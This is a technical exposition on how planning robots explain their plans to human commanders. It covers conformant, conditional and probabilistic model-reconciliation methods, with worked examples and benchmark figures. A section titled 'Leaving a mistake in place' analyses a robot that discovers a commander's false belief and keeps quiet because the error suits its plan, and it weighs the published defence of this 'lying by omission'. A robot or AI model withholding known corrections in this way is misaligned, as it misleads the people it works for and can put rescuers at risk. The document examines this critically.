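One line of the algorithm's published pseudocode needs correcting. It adds a condition from the robot's model only if both Mₘₐₓ and Mₘᵢₙ lack it, but the paper's text also allows adding a condition that one of them already has. Suppose the plan uses a corridor that the commander may or may not think is clear. The corridor is clear in Mₘₐₓ but not in Mₘᵢₙ, so the explanation produced by the pseudocode would never include that the corridor is clear, and the plan would never become executable in Mₘᵢₙ.

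### Three updates for sixteen commanders

In the running search-and-rescue example, the robot's four doubts concern what the commander believes about the path from P1 to P9, the path from P4 to P5, the robot's use of its hands, and the need for hands to clear a passage. The search returns three updates:

- The robot can't use its hands.
- Clearing a passage requires usable hands.
- The path from P1 to P9 is not clear.

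All three updates already hold in Mₘᵢₙ, where the program has resolved every uncertainty to the robot's disadvantage. The plan must therefore have been executable there before the updates, which only rule out better plans in Mₘₐₓ. The first two updates depend on each other. If the commander learned only that the robot can't use its hands, she might still expect it to clear rubble without them, and if she learned only that clearing rubble requires hands, she might still think the robot can use them. The third update removes the route through P9.

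The explanation doesn't mention the path from P4 to P5. The plan stays optimal whatever she believes about that path, so the robot can remain uncertain about her belief. The three updates reduce the sixteen possible models to two.

The actual commander in the example didn't know about the robot's hands, but she knew that clearing a passage requires hands. The second update was unnecessary because it told her something she already believed. The robot couldn't safely leave it out, since it didn't know which of the sixteen models was hers.

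The 2018 paper also describes her as wrongly believing that the path from P1 to P9 is unusable. This conflicts with the third update, which must match the robot's model and so implies that the path really is blocked. If she already thought it was blocked, the third update was also unnecessary. Sreedharan and colleagues repeat both statements in their book.

A conformant explanation normally includes some updates that the listener doesn't need. With the probabilities invented earlier for this example, all three updates would be new to only 5.6 per cent of commanders. On average, a commander would already know 1.4 of the three.

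Sreedharan and colleagues warn that redundant information can annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot. This is plausible, but their 2021 user studies didn't test it. The researchers left out conformant explanations on the grounds that these have the same properties as minimally complete ones. Both kinds do make the plan optimal in the person's model, but this is little evidence of how people react to being told what they already know.

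One remedy is to make the search penalize updates about doubtful conditions more than updates about errors the commander certainly has. This steers the search toward explanations made up of known errors, which can't contain superfluous updates. Such an explanation may need more updates in total, and sometimes none exists, as in the search-and-rescue example, where all four points are doubtful.

### Run times

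The 2018 comparison of separate explanations with the single search covered two, four, eight and sixteen models. Its table lists run times without a unit, but the paper's other run times are in seconds.

| Possible models | Separate explanations | Single search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.95 | 11.11 |
| 4 | 41.71 | 37.01 |
| 8 | 195.81 | 117.26 |
| 16 | 936.30 | 291.88 |

With sixteen models, the single search is 3.2 times as fast as the separate searches and, unlike them, produces one explanation that works for everyone. But each additional doubt doubles the number of models, and it multiplied the search time by between 2.5 and 3.3. If the time kept growing by a factor of 2.5 per doubt, ten doubts would take about twenty hours.

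Counting the possible sets of updates helps explain why the gain isn't larger. Suppose the commander has d errors that the robot knows about and there are k doubtful conditions. The single search has d + k allowed updates, so it has at most 2ᵈ × 2ᵏ sets to examine. A separate search for one model considers a doubtful condition only if that model has it wrong, so it is usually smaller. Together, the separate searches have at most 2ᵈ × 3ᵏ sets. With four doubtful conditions, the ratio of these two limits is 81 to 16, or about five to one. This is only a rough guide, because both methods stop when they find an explanation.

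The search time depends on the type of problem as well as the number of models. In the 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues ran the search on thirty benchmark problems with three doubtful conditions each, using a 12-core workstation. The block-stacking problems took between 2 and 343 seconds, the rover problems between 4 and 183, and the logistics problems between 55 and 1,748. Working with a set of possible models has another drawback, according to *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), because the robot must either ask the person many questions or give her a lot of information. The paper's method avoids this by learning a stand-in for the mental model that predicts how explanations will affect the person.

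### Complexity and faster methods

Uncertainty about the commander doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class. In 2022, Sreedharan and colleagues proved the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete for one known model and left extensions such as model uncertainty to future work. With a known model, the updates have to pass a quick check against every shorter plan.

For a conformant explanation, π must work in every possible mental model after the updates, and no shorter plan may work in any of them. A program can still check this quickly for any one combination of a model and a shorter plan, so the problem stays in Σ₂ᵖ, provided that every action costs 1, as in the 2022 paper. The problem is also at least as hard as the version with a known model, which is the special case with only one possible model. However, the 2022 proof of hardness uses actions that require facts to be false, so it doesn't settle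 whether the problem is equally hard when all preconditions are positive.

The check for optimality takes most of the time, and the 2021 article describes a cheaper substitute for known models. It accepts an explanation if three conditions hold:

- The plan is valid in the updated model.
- The plan has become cheaper than before, or the plan the person expected no longer works.
- Every action in the plan contributes something that a later action or the goal needs.

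On two of the logistics problems, this shortcut reduced the time from 95–100 seconds to 36, but it returned three updates where five were necessary, so the plan remained suboptimal in the person's model. In a conformant search, the same shortcut would remove the guarantee that the explanation works for every possible model, which is the reason for using the method.

Vasileiou and colleagues use weighted logical statements, which can handle more general kinds of uncertainty. They score explanations by what they call explanatory gain and explanatory power. They don't require an explanation to work in every possible model, so their method doesn't replace the conformant search.

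In 2026, Sreedharan and Bercher compared four methods on 100 problems with one known mental model and a 30-minute limit per problem. They made the models by randomly adding or deleting five facts in the initial state. Blind search and the translation into a leader-follower game (Stackelberg planning) both solved all 100. The logic-based hitting-set method solved 70, and a translation into planning with actions that have several possible outcomes solved 18.

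No method was fastest on every problem. In block-stacking, where the shortest explanations averaged about three updates, blind search took between 9 and 16 seconds on average, and the leader-follower game took between 2 and 7. On the largest air-travel problems, which needed about two updates, blind search took 50 seconds and the game took 328. Sreedharan and Bercher attribute blind search's good results to the short explanations. Conformant explanations have to cover more models and may be longer, which would make blind search less attractive.

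The leader-follower translation looks easy to adapt to conformant explanations. It keeps two copies of the facts, both starting from the person's initial state. The leader applies its updates to both copies and then runs the robot's plan on one, while the follower looks for a shorter plan on the other. In the adapted version, the leader could run the plan on a copy that starts from Mₘᵢₙ and the follower could search a copy that starts from Mₘₐₓ, so the game would perform the two-model test directly. Sreedharan and Bercher tested only the version with a known model, so we don't know whether this would be faster than the 2018 search.

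## Asking the person questions before explaining

A conformant explanation suits a commander who has no time to talk. If she can answer a question or two, the robot may be able to explain less, or nothing at all. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, the robot asks whether she is aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed, and she says yes. The plan is then optimal in every mental model that fits her answer, so the robot stops there. If she had said the path was free, the robot would have gone back to its conformant explanation, which has three updates in the search-and-rescue example. (The path from P1 to P4 isn't one of the four doubts listed for that example, so the exchange only illustrates the idea.)

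### Mixing questions with updates

This is called a conditional explanation. It is a policy, meaning a rule that picks the next step based on the current pair of models, Mₘₐₓ and Mₘᵢₙ. Each step is either an update or a question about one doubtful condition. The policy ends when the plan passes the two-model test from the conformant search.

An update changes the commander's beliefs, while her answer to a question changes only the robot's information about her. Her answer may reveal that she is wrong. If she thinks a blocked path is clear, the program marks the path as clear in both models, because both describe her beliefs.

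In the building with two locked doors, the conformant explanation consists of two updates: the robot has a keycard, and rubble blocks the passage beyond the middle room. The robot could instead ask the commander whether the southern door is locked. If she thinks it is unlocked, she already expects the southern route, and the robot can stop after one question. If she knows it is locked, the robot still has to give both updates, which makes three steps in all.

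A designer can also start from a finished conformant explanation, turn each update about a doubtful condition into a question, and give the update only if the answer shows that the person needs it. This avoids unnecessary updates but can make the conversation longer. With the probabilities invented earlier for the search-and-rescue example, the three updates become three questions followed by an average of 1.6 updates, for a total of 4.6 steps instead of 3.

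### Searching through both answers

To look for a better policy, the program searches an AND-OR graph. At each point the robot can choose between several steps, and only one of them has to work out (the OR). A question has two possible answers, and the policy needs a continuation for both (the AND), because the robot can't choose which one it gets. Sreedharan and colleagues use AO*, a standard algorithm for such graphs:

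1. Follow the best policy so far to a point that it doesn't yet cover.
2. Work out the result of each possible step from there and run the two-model test on it. A result that passes costs nothing further and counts as solved.
3. Pass the new costs back up the graph. Each point takes the cost of its cheapest step, and a question counts as solved only when both of its answers do.
4. Stop if the starting point now counts as solved. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

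Every question and every update counts as one step. The search can't loop, because each update brings the person's model closer to the robot's and each question settles a doubt. Each doubtful condition can be unsettled, settled as something she believes, or settled as something she doesn't, so k doubts give up to 3ᵏ situations, compared with 2ᵏ in the conformant search. With ten doubts, that is up to 59,049 situations compared with 1,024.

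The published pseudocode needs some repairs. Its running minimum should start at infinity, because it now starts at zero and no real cost can replace it. The pseudocode also lets the robot remove a condition from the person's model only when the robot is sure the condition is there. In the building with the locked doors, the robot would then have to ask about the passage beyond the middle room before it could mention the rubble. The search would never consider the two-update conformant explanation, even though it is meant to compare asking questions with that explanation.

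### Why the ordinary search avoids questions

Standard AO* calculates the cost of a question as 1 plus the costs of both branches, even though the commander will give only one answer.

Take the exchange about the collapsed path. One answer leads to no updates and the other to the conformant explanation of three updates, so the question costs 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. Explaining straight away costs 3, and the search never asks. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore discount the dearer branch. If the branches cost c₁ and c₂, the question costs

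1 + min(c₁, c₂) + γ · max(c₁, c₂),

where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses.

| γ | Cost of asking | Cost of explaining at once | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 | 3 | explain |
| 0.4 | 1 + 0 + 1.2 = 2.2 | 3 | ask |
| 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 3 | ask |

If both answers are equally likely, a robot that asks needs 1 + ½ · 0 + ½ · 3 = 2.5 steps on average. Asking is then the better choice, and the discounted search selects it. But γ doesn't depend on how likely each answer is. If only one commander in ten gives the convenient answer, asking takes 3.7 steps on average, and a search with γ = 0.4 still selects it. With these step counts, asking is better only when the convenient answer has a probability above one third.

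The discount also compounds with each question. Suppose the robot can ask three such questions, each of which may end the conversation, and must give the three updates if none does. With γ = 0.4, asking all three has a discounted total of about 1.75, lower than the 2.2 for asking one. But if no answer ends the conversation, the commander has to go through three questions and three updates. If each question has a one in five chance of ending the conversation, the average is almost four steps, whereas giving the updates without asking would take three.

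With a suitable heuristic, standard AO* is guaranteed to find the policy with the lowest total cost. The 2021 article acknowledges that this guarantee is lost when γ is not 1. This matters less than it sounds, because the total adds up the costs of different branches, and a single commander goes through only one of them. Every branch still ends with the two-model test, so the explanation works if the commander's answers are right.

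The annotated model contains a probability p(f) for each doubtful condition, so a designer who trusts these probabilities could use the average cost and omit γ. The published experiments used γ = 0.4.

### When asking saves steps

Instead of asking about a doubtful condition, the robot can always state the truth about it. Suppose a commander who has the condition right needs t further steps, and one who has it wrong needs u. Asking takes 1 + t or 1 + u steps, while stating the truth always takes 1 + t, because it leaves every commander with the correct belief. So if questions and updates count equally, asking can beat telling only when u is smaller than t, that is, when a mistaken commander needs less explanation than an informed one.

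This happens at the southern door, where a commander who wrongly thinks the door is unlocked needs no updates and one who knows it is locked needs two.

The same argument applies to the published exchange. The researchers don't make clear whether the path from P1 to P4 has really collapsed. If it has, the robot could say so, which would put every commander in the position of the one who answered yes. The conformant explanation would then need one update instead of three. Branch costs of 0 and 3 therefore make sense only if the commander who says yes is wrong.

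Another, more innocent reason to ask is that a yes-or-no question may be less trouble for the commander than an update she has to take in and remember. Suppose a question takes her effort q, an update takes effort 1, and she already knows the fact with probability p. Asking first and telling her only if necessary takes q + (1 − p) on average, which is less than 1 when q is less than p. In the search-and-rescue example, she has a 0.9 probability of knowing that clearing a passage requires hands, so asking is worthwhile even if the question takes a fair amount of effort. She has only a 0.2 probability of knowing that the robot can't use its hands, so the robot should probably just tell her.

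### Guessing the answers first

Searching through every combination of answers is slow. On the thirty benchmark problems in the 2021 article, the conditional search took between 9 and 1,783 seconds. Sreedharan and colleagues also describe an anytime version, which produces a usable explanation early and can look for shorter ones if time remains.

At each doubtful condition, this version tries assuming that the commander holds the belief and assuming that she doesn't, and it records which assumption it has made. It searches depth-first, following one line of assumptions and updates as far as it can before trying another. When the plan passes the two-model test, the robot asks the commander whether the assumptions behind that result are correct. If they are, it gives her the updates it has found. If some are wrong, it discards the possibilities that her answers rule out and continues searching.

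In the example with the locked doors, the program might start by assuming that she thinks the southern door is unlocked. The plan then passes immediately, and the robot only has to ask her whether she does think so. Even if the assumption is wrong, her answer tells the robot what she believes about that door.

The anytime version found its first explanation within 30 seconds on all thirty problems. Because it accepts the first explanation that works, it can ask about conditions that a better explanation would not involve, and its conversations were often longer than the conditional version's. It makes most sense when the commander is already waiting for an answer.

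### What to ask and how to put it

The conditional search assumes the robot can ask about any condition in the model. "Is a tucked arm a precondition of your move action?" may suit an engineer, but most people don't think about robots in those terms. *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning* (Grover, Smith and Kambhampati, 2020) turns such questions into small planning tasks. The robot describes a starting situation and a goal, and the person says how the robot would get there, or whether it could.

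The paper's example again uses the Fetch robot, which doesn't know whether its teammate is aware of the two requirements for driving, a tucked arm and a lowered torso, so there are four possible models. The robot could ask her how to get from room A to room B. If she answers "just move", she knows of neither requirement. But in the paper's model, tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the answer "tuck, then move" fits the other three models.

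To avoid such ambiguity, Grover and colleagues test one doubtful condition at a time, with all the others already satisfied. The robot says that its torso is lowered and asks whether it can now reach room B just by moving. "No" means she knows about the arm, and "yes" means she doesn't. This takes roughly one question per doubtful condition. Combining questions barely reduced the number, and with ten unknown conditions the method still asked more than nine on average. But the robot can prepare the questions in advance and ask them in any order.

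Grover and colleagues try to identify the person's whole model, which is more than a robot needs when it has one plan to explain. In the locked-doors example, the robot may be able to stop asking questions after she answers about the southern door, even though it still doesn't know what she thinks of the middle passage. Grover and colleagues leave choosing questions by the value of the information to future work. The conditional search does choose questions for their effect on the explanation, but it doesn't address how to word them, so the two methods would complement each other.

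The same difficulty exists outside robotics. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) covers programs that learn how a person sorts options into categories. Asking the person directly about the model's parameters works reliably only if they understand the model thoroughly. Inferring the parameters from examples is easier for them, but many versions of the model usually fit the examples, partly because nobody chose the examples to be informative.

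One question can also settle several doubts when the person's beliefs are linked. In the earlier example, each commander has either an old map with four errors or a newer one without them. If the robot keeps a list of two models, it can learn which map she has by asking about any one of the four corridors. In an annotated model the four doubts are independent, so the robot can't infer anything about the other three corridors from an answer about one.

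The wording of a question can change the belief that the robot is asking about. If the robot asks "Are you aware that the path has collapsed?", it also tells the commander that the path has collapsed. If this is true, the robot has already given her the update, whatever she answers. If the path is open, the question may give her a false belief. Asking "Do you think that path is open?" avoids both effects.

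### When the answer is wrong

In the published experiments, the program looked up each answer in the simulated person's true model, so the answers were always right. Real people mishear, guess, or claim to know something because they don't want to look ignorant. The conditional policy has no protection against wrong answers, because each answer permanently removes every model that conflicts with it, possibly including the commander's actual model.

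Suppose one commander in five thinks the southern door is unlocked, and one answer in ten is wrong. When a commander says it is unlocked, the probability that she really thinks so is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

If the robot stops talking at this point, its plan will look impossible to almost a third of these commanders. An answer that lets the robot skip the explanation is riskiest to accept when that answer was unlikely beforehand. The robot could check it with another question or give the two updates anyway.

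Planning tasks add another source of error. Grover and colleagues assume that the person plans optimally, but someone who says that the robot can't reach room B may have overlooked a way to get there. The robot would then wrongly infer that she knows about a requirement she has never heard of.

A more cautious program treats answers as evidence and adjusts the probabilities, as Marshal does with its weighted models. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) does this when explaining task plans, using a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning model in which the true state is hidden and the program has only imperfect evidence of it. The hidden state is the user's level of cognitive skill, which a neural network estimates. The model also allows for uncertainty about whether the user will accept an explanation. Skill is much coarser than individual beliefs, but the same kind of model could represent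 a commander who sometimes gives wrong answers.

*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) approximates the person's model from records of dialogues in which both sides present arguments. It draws on an older classification that separates information-seeking dialogues from persuasion. A conditional explanation switches between the two, and the person may not notice when the robot moves from asking to persuading.

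### Leaving a mistake in place

In their 2018 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues concede that their method could count as lying by omission, because the robot uses gaps in the commander's knowledge to say less. They reply that people also explain selectively, giving a few of the many reasons that could account for an event.

The reply justifies some of what the robot does. Nobody wants to hear about every piece of rubble in the building, and a minimally complete explanation also leaves harmless errors uncorrected. But the robot has asked the commander about the southern door, has learned that she is wrong, and keeps quiet because her mistake is convenient. If she then sends a rescuer without a keycard along the same route, he will find a locked door. The explanation is also fragile. If someone else tells her that the door is locked, the robot's plan will look impossible to her, whereas a conformant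 explanation would still hold.

The evidence that people are selective is also weaker than the reply suggests. In the map study by the same group, volunteers were mostly selective only when the researchers asked them to be brief.

On the ethical question, the researchers cite *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018), a study in which 147 people judged misleading behaviour in a search-and-rescue team. In one scenario, a teammate doesn't understand a detour. The true explanation would have to mention several piles of rubble, so it would be quicker to claim falsely that one door is blocked. Opinions across the study were split for and against, with little in between. Participants were more comfortable with misleading a robot than a person. Only 15 per cent of those with a human teammate objected to a true explanation that had played no part in the planning. The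 study tested false statements and after-the-fact reasons, so it doesn't show how people feel about a robot that discovers their mistake and says nothing.

A designer could require the robot to correct every mistake that an answer reveals. At the southern door, the robot would have to say that the door is locked, that it has a keycard and that there is rubble beyond the middle room. With the question, that makes four steps, twice as many as in the conformant explanation. In general, if a question counts as much as an update, this rule removes the whole advantage of asking, which came from leaving some mistakes uncorrected. If questions counted for less, asking would still help by sparing people from hearing what they already know. A less strict rule would have the robot correct only the mistakes that the commander or her team might act on, but the robot would need to know something about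 their plans as well as its own.

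## Accepting an explanation that only probably works

Conformant and conditional explanations end only when the plan passes in every model the robot still considers possible. A single far-fetched belief can therefore add an update to every explanation the robot gives. A designer who finds this too strict can let the robot stop once the explanation is likely enough to work.

### A threshold below 1

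The robustness R(E) of an explanation E is the total likelihood of the models in which it works, and a conformant explanation has R(E) = 1. To accept a less robust explanation, the designer chooses a threshold ρ, such as 0.95, and the program searches for the shortest E with R(E) ≥ ρ. The algorithms that Sreedharan and colleagues published in 2018 stop only when the robustness reaches 1.

In the search-and-rescue example, a lower threshold could let the robot leave out one of the three updates in the conformant explanation, that clearing a passage requires hands. With the probabilities invented earlier, the commander already knows this with a probability of 0.9. If she does, the other two updates are enough, so the shorter explanation has a robustness of at least 0.9. Its robustness is at most 0.96, because it must fail in the most relaxed model that remains, where she thinks clearing needs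 no hands and the path from P4 to P5 is clear. That model has a probability of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

Computing R(E) is harder than checking that it equals 1. The two-model test shows whether the plan works in every model, but if the plan fails in some, the test doesn't show how probable those models are. Computing R(E) exactly may require checking all 2ᵏ models. A longer explanation also isn't necessarily safer, because a true update can lower the robustness, as the keycard did for commander A.

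A designer can still use the two-model test to get a lower bound on robustness. The program builds Mₘₐₓ and Mₘᵢₙ as if the commander certainly didn't hold a few unlikely beliefs, then runs the ordinary conformant search. If there are two such beliefs, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, the resulting explanation has a robustness of at least 0.95. This is true even if the beliefs are correlated, because the probability that she holds at least one of them can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, 0.05.

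### Two shut doors

Suppose a robot takes the long way round because the shortcut leads through two doors and both are shut. The commander will expect the shortcut only if she thinks both doors are open. The robot gives each of these beliefs a probability of 0.1 and treats them as independent, so it puts the probability that she holds both at 0.01. Saying nothing has a robustness of 0.99. Telling her about either shut door raises it to 1. The conformant search always includes this update, because both doors are open in Mₘₐₓ.

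Whether the update is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure is. Suppose an update carries a penalty of 1, and leaving the commander with a plan that looks wrong to her carries a penalty of F. If she thinks each door is open with probability p, the expected penalty for silence is p²F, so the robot should speak when p is greater than 1/√F. At p = 0.1, it should speak only if F is more than 100.

Now suppose F is 20, perhaps because she would stop the robot and call it back.

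| Probability that she thinks each door is open | Probability that silence works | Average cost of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | say nothing |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.8 | say nothing |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.8 | tell her |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.0 | tell her |

The choice changes at a probability of about 0.22. If she can ask "why not the shortcut?" and get the update then, F may be only about 2, and the robot can stay silent up to a probability of 0.71. With F = 200, it should speak at 0.07 or above.

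### Worst case, expected cost or threshold

With more than one shortcut, the designer can choose from a range of explanations. Suppose there are three shortcuts, each blocked by its own pair of shut doors, and the commander thinks the shortcuts are open with independent probabilities of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01. Each shortcut takes only one update to rule out.

| Shortcuts ruled out | Updates | Robustness | Average total cost with F = 20 |
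|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.676 | 6.49 |
| the first | 1 | 0.901 | 2.98 |
| the first and second | 2 | 0.990 | 2.20 |
| all three | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |

A designer who plans for the worst case wants the shortest explanation with R(E) = 1, which has three updates. One who sets a threshold ρ for R(E) needs one update at ρ = 0.9 and two at ρ = 0.95. A designer can also minimize the expected cost, |E| + F(1 − R(E)), where |E| is the number of updates. With F = 20, this gives two updates, and a third is worthwhile only when F exceeds 100. Without the |E| term, the program would maximize the probability of success and always choose a conformant explanation.

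A safety briefing should be designed for the worst case, because an extra sentence is a small burden compared with an injury, and the probability of a rare misunderstanding is the hardest to estimate. But even a conformant explanation only guarantees that the listener will accept the plan. After hearing that the first door is shut, the commander may still think the second is open. If someone could be trapped behind it, the designer has to require the explanation to say that the second door is shut too, whether or not the plan depends on it.

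Expected cost suits routine use, such as a robot that delivers parcels in an office. The robot makes similar trips every day, so the average is informative, and puzzled staff can ask.

A threshold is useful when nobody can quantify F, or when an organisation wants a standard it can state and audit. But it treats trivial and dangerous errands alike unless someone changes ρ. Small failure rates also add up. If a robot explains twenty plans a day with a robustness of 0.95 each, and the failures are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one plan will look wrong. If the failures aren't independent, they may all affect the few people who have an old map.

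### Raising the person's degree of belief

Vasileiou and colleagues (2024) look for explanations that make the robot's conclusion more probable to the person, without setting a threshold. They represent the person's model as weighted logical statements. The conclusion is a statement φ, such as "this plan is optimal", that follows from what the robot knows. The person's degree of belief in φ, written P(φ), is the total probability of the combinations of facts in which φ is true.

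An explanation has two parts. The first, ε⁺, contains statements from the robot's knowledge that she should accept, and the second, ε⁻, contains statements of her own that she should give up. The pair counts as an explanation if

P(φ | ε⁺) > P(φ) and P(ε⁺ | ¬ε⁻) > P(ε⁺).

Any increase is enough, however small, so the researchers need a way to rank explanations. They define explanatory gain as

G = log₂[P(φ | ε⁺) / P(φ)] + log₂[P(ε⁺ | ¬ε⁻) / P(ε⁺)].

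Explanatory power is G + γ(P(ε⁺) + P(ε⁻)), where γ, a number from 0 to 1, weights the initial probabilities of the statements. This γ is unrelated to the discount in the search for questions.

One of the paper's abstract examples fits a commander who thinks that inspectors have been through the building and that, if they have, there is no rubble in the north. Each statement has a weight of 2. The robot knows that inspectors have been there, that there is rubble all the same, and that with rubble in the north the southern route is best. Her degree of belief in the southern route starts at 0.5. Accepting the rubble and the rule about the southern route would raise it to 1, but those two statements conflict with her own beliefs and have a joint probability of only 0.096. The robot therefore also asks her to give up the idea that an inspected building has no rubble, which raises the joint probability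 to 0.5. The gain is 1 + 2.38 = 3.38, and with γ = 0.5 the power is 3.88. (The paper has 3.47 and 3.96, because it uses 0.09 in place of 0.096.)

Most of this gain comes from the second term, which is larger when the explanation was initially less believable. If ε⁺ had started at 0.01 instead of 0.1 and ended at the same value, the gain would have been 3.3 higher, while the part of the power that rewards plausible statements would have dropped by at most 0.09. The score can therefore favour explanations that the person finds hard to accept.

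P(φ | ε⁺) and robustness can also differ when beliefs are linked. Suppose there are two shortcuts, each behind a single shut door. With probability 0.1, the commander has an old map that shows both doors open; otherwise, she has a current one that shows both shut. The robot tells her that the first door is shut. Conditioning on this statement leaves only the current map, so P(φ | ε⁺), the probability that she accepts the plan, is 1. But a commander with the old map who hears about the first door may still think the second is open and expect the robot to use it, so the robustness is 0.9.

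Conditioning is correct if the commander is unsure which map is right, because she can then use the news about the first door to decide which one to trust. If she is sure of her map and only the robot is unsure which one she has, conditioning overstates the chance of success. Vasileiou and colleagues say their probabilities reflect the robot's uncertainty about the person, so the formula can overstate that chance.

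### The algorithm and its run times

The algorithm looks for statements that are true in the most probable situations in which the conclusion holds:

1. Find the statements that the robot and the person share. Give each of the robot's other statements a weight as large as all of the person's weights together.
2. Use a logic solver to find the k most probable combinations of facts in which φ is true. The experiments with two models used k = 200.
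3. Collect the robot's statements that are true in all k combinations.
4. If these statements and the shared ones together imply φ, pass them to the group's older hitting-set method, which picks out an explanation and the statements to give up.
5. Otherwise, reduce k by one and go back to step 3.

The total probability of the k combinations is a lower bound on the probability of ε⁺, so a larger k favours statements that the person finds plausible. A larger k also leaves fewer statements for the older method to search.

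However, the older method ignores the weights and treats whatever the person keeps believing as certain. Suppose the southern route is best because there is rubble in the north and the middle door is locked. The commander's only relevant belief is that the door is locked, and its weight of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.52. The algorithm leaves out the lock because that statement is already in her model. It reports the rubble and the rule that the two obstacles together make the southern route best. Her degree of belief that the route is best then rises from 0.5 to 0.68, but mentioning the lock as well would have raised it to 1. A designer who needs a particular probability of success would have to check it separately.

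The experiments compared this algorithm with the version that has no weights. To make the person's model, the researchers removed between 10 and 50 per cent of the robot's statements and cut parts out of an equal share. The table gives average times in seconds for the problems that each version solved within the 500-second limit.

| Statements removed | Planning, no weights | Planning, with weights | Scheduling, no weights | Scheduling, with weights |
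|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.0 | 59.7 | 51.4 | 33.1 |
| 20% | 69.2 | 71.8 | 40.9 | 28.0 |
| 30% | 67.9 | 68.8 | 60.3 | 37.1 |
| 40% | 82.6 | 84.0 | 35.7 | 22.9 |
| 50% | 84.3 | 89.9 | 34.4 | 21.5 |

In scheduling, both versions solved the same number of problems, and the weighted one took about a third less time. The paper also describes it as faster in planning, although its average time was slightly higher in four of the five tests. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the weighted version solved two or three more problems, which may have been hard ones. It did worse on randomly generated logic problems, solving 20 or 21 of about 32 while the other version solved 23 to 29, because the solver often ran out of time looking for the most probable combinations.

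The explanations grew longer as the models differed more. The researchers didn't report the gain or power of the explanations in these tests, and no people took part, so the results are evidence about speed and length only.

Vasileiou and colleagues published a revised version in a journal in September 2025, adding the example of an office robot that avoids the shorter corridor and could give either foot traffic or maintenance work as the reason. An abstract reprinted in March 2026 adds no new results. *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which the robot and the user disagree about how probable an outcome is. It presents a basic search and an optimized one, and the optimized search was consistently better in computational experiments. The paper also reports a user study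 on types of explanation.

### When the probabilities are wrong

All of these methods can stop too early if the probabilities are wrong. The 2018 experiments used equal probabilities, and the 2024 experiments used random weights. Neither varied the probabilities to see when a different explanation would become the better choice.

In the two-door example, a moderate error in the probabilities does little harm. If the probability that the commander thinks a given door is open is 0.2 instead of 0.1, silence fails 4 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, and with F = 20 it is still the better choice. Wrongly assuming that her two beliefs are independent does more harm. If both come from the same old map, she holds both or neither, so at the original probability of 0.1 silence fails 10 per cent of the time. Its average cost is 2, twice the cost of the update.

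If we assume nothing about how the beliefs are linked, the probability that she holds both is between 0 and 0.1, so silence is a safe choice whenever F is below 10. When F is between 10 and 100, assuming independence still favours silence, but the right choice depends on how the beliefs are actually linked. A designer who can't find out should probably give her the update.

Checking a high robustness directly takes a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that silence works at least 99 per cent of the time, the robot would need to see 299 comparable commanders in a row accept the plan. For a robustness of 95 per cent, it would need 59. An office robot might collect that much evidence in a few weeks, but a rescue robot probably never will, which is another reason to plan for the worst case in dangerous work.

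*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* starts by treating every possible model as equally likely and updates the probabilities during the dialogue. For the two doors, this would give a probability of 0.25 that the commander thinks both are open. With F = 20, the robot would mention a door at first and could stop later if the dialogue showed that such mistakes were rare. In this example, starting with equal probabilities risks explaining too much rather than too little.

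Even a robustness of 1 depends on an estimate. If there is a 3 per cent chance that the commander's model isn't in the completion set, the conformant explanation is sure to work for only 97 per cent of commanders, compared with about 96 per cent for silence. The designer may then gain more by looking for beliefs missing from the annotated model than by having the robot mention a door.

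## How much longer robust explanations are

An explanation that has to work for every possible commander usually has more updates than one for a commander whose beliefs the robot knows. Simple arguments give an upper limit on the difference. Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) measured the actual lengths on thirty benchmark problems.

### Limits on the length

As before, d is the number of errors the robot knows about and k is the number of doubtful conditions. For a possible model M, let ℓ(M) be the number of updates in its minimally complete explanation, and let E* be the shortest conformant explanation.

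E* works for a commander with model M, even if the robot leaves out any updates she already believes. The remaining updates form an explanation for M, so there are at least ℓ(M) of them. This holds for every possible model, so E* is at least as long as the longest of the separate minimal explanations. A single far-fetched model can therefore make the explanation longer for everyone.

Correcting all d errors and stating the truth about all k doubtful conditions always works, so E* has at most d + k updates. A tighter limit comes from the model M₀, in which the commander is right about every doubtful condition. Stating the truth about those conditions turns every possible model into M₀, and the robot can then give the explanation for M₀. Together, these arguments show that

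max ℓ(M) ≤ |E*| ≤ ℓ(M₀) + k ≤ d + k.

Each doubt therefore adds at most one update to the number needed by a commander who has no mistakes on the doubtful points. If that commander needs two updates and there are three doubts, the conformant explanation has between two and five updates.

A robust explanation can be longer than the lower limit, as in the building with the locked doors. Commander A needs no updates and commander B needs one, but an explanation that works for both commanders needs two. The full completion set also contains a commander who knows the southern door is locked but thinks the passage beyond the middle room is clear. She needs both updates, so an explanation for the whole set needs no more updates than one for her alone.

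### Thirty benchmark problems

The benchmark has ten problems each from Blocksworld (the block-stacking domain), Logistics and Rover. For each problem, the researchers removed five random conditions (d = 5) from the robot's model to make the simulated listener's model. They marked three random conditions (k = 3) in the listener's model as only possibly present, so no explanation should need more than eight updates. The conditional search used a discount of γ = 0.4, and the anytime figures are for the first explanation it found.

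The article lists the results problem by problem. The averages below are arithmetic on the table in the authors' copy of July 2021.

| Method | Updates | Questions | Total steps | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant | 3.7 | 0 | 3.7 | 253 |
| Conditional | 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 387 |
| Anytime | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 20 |

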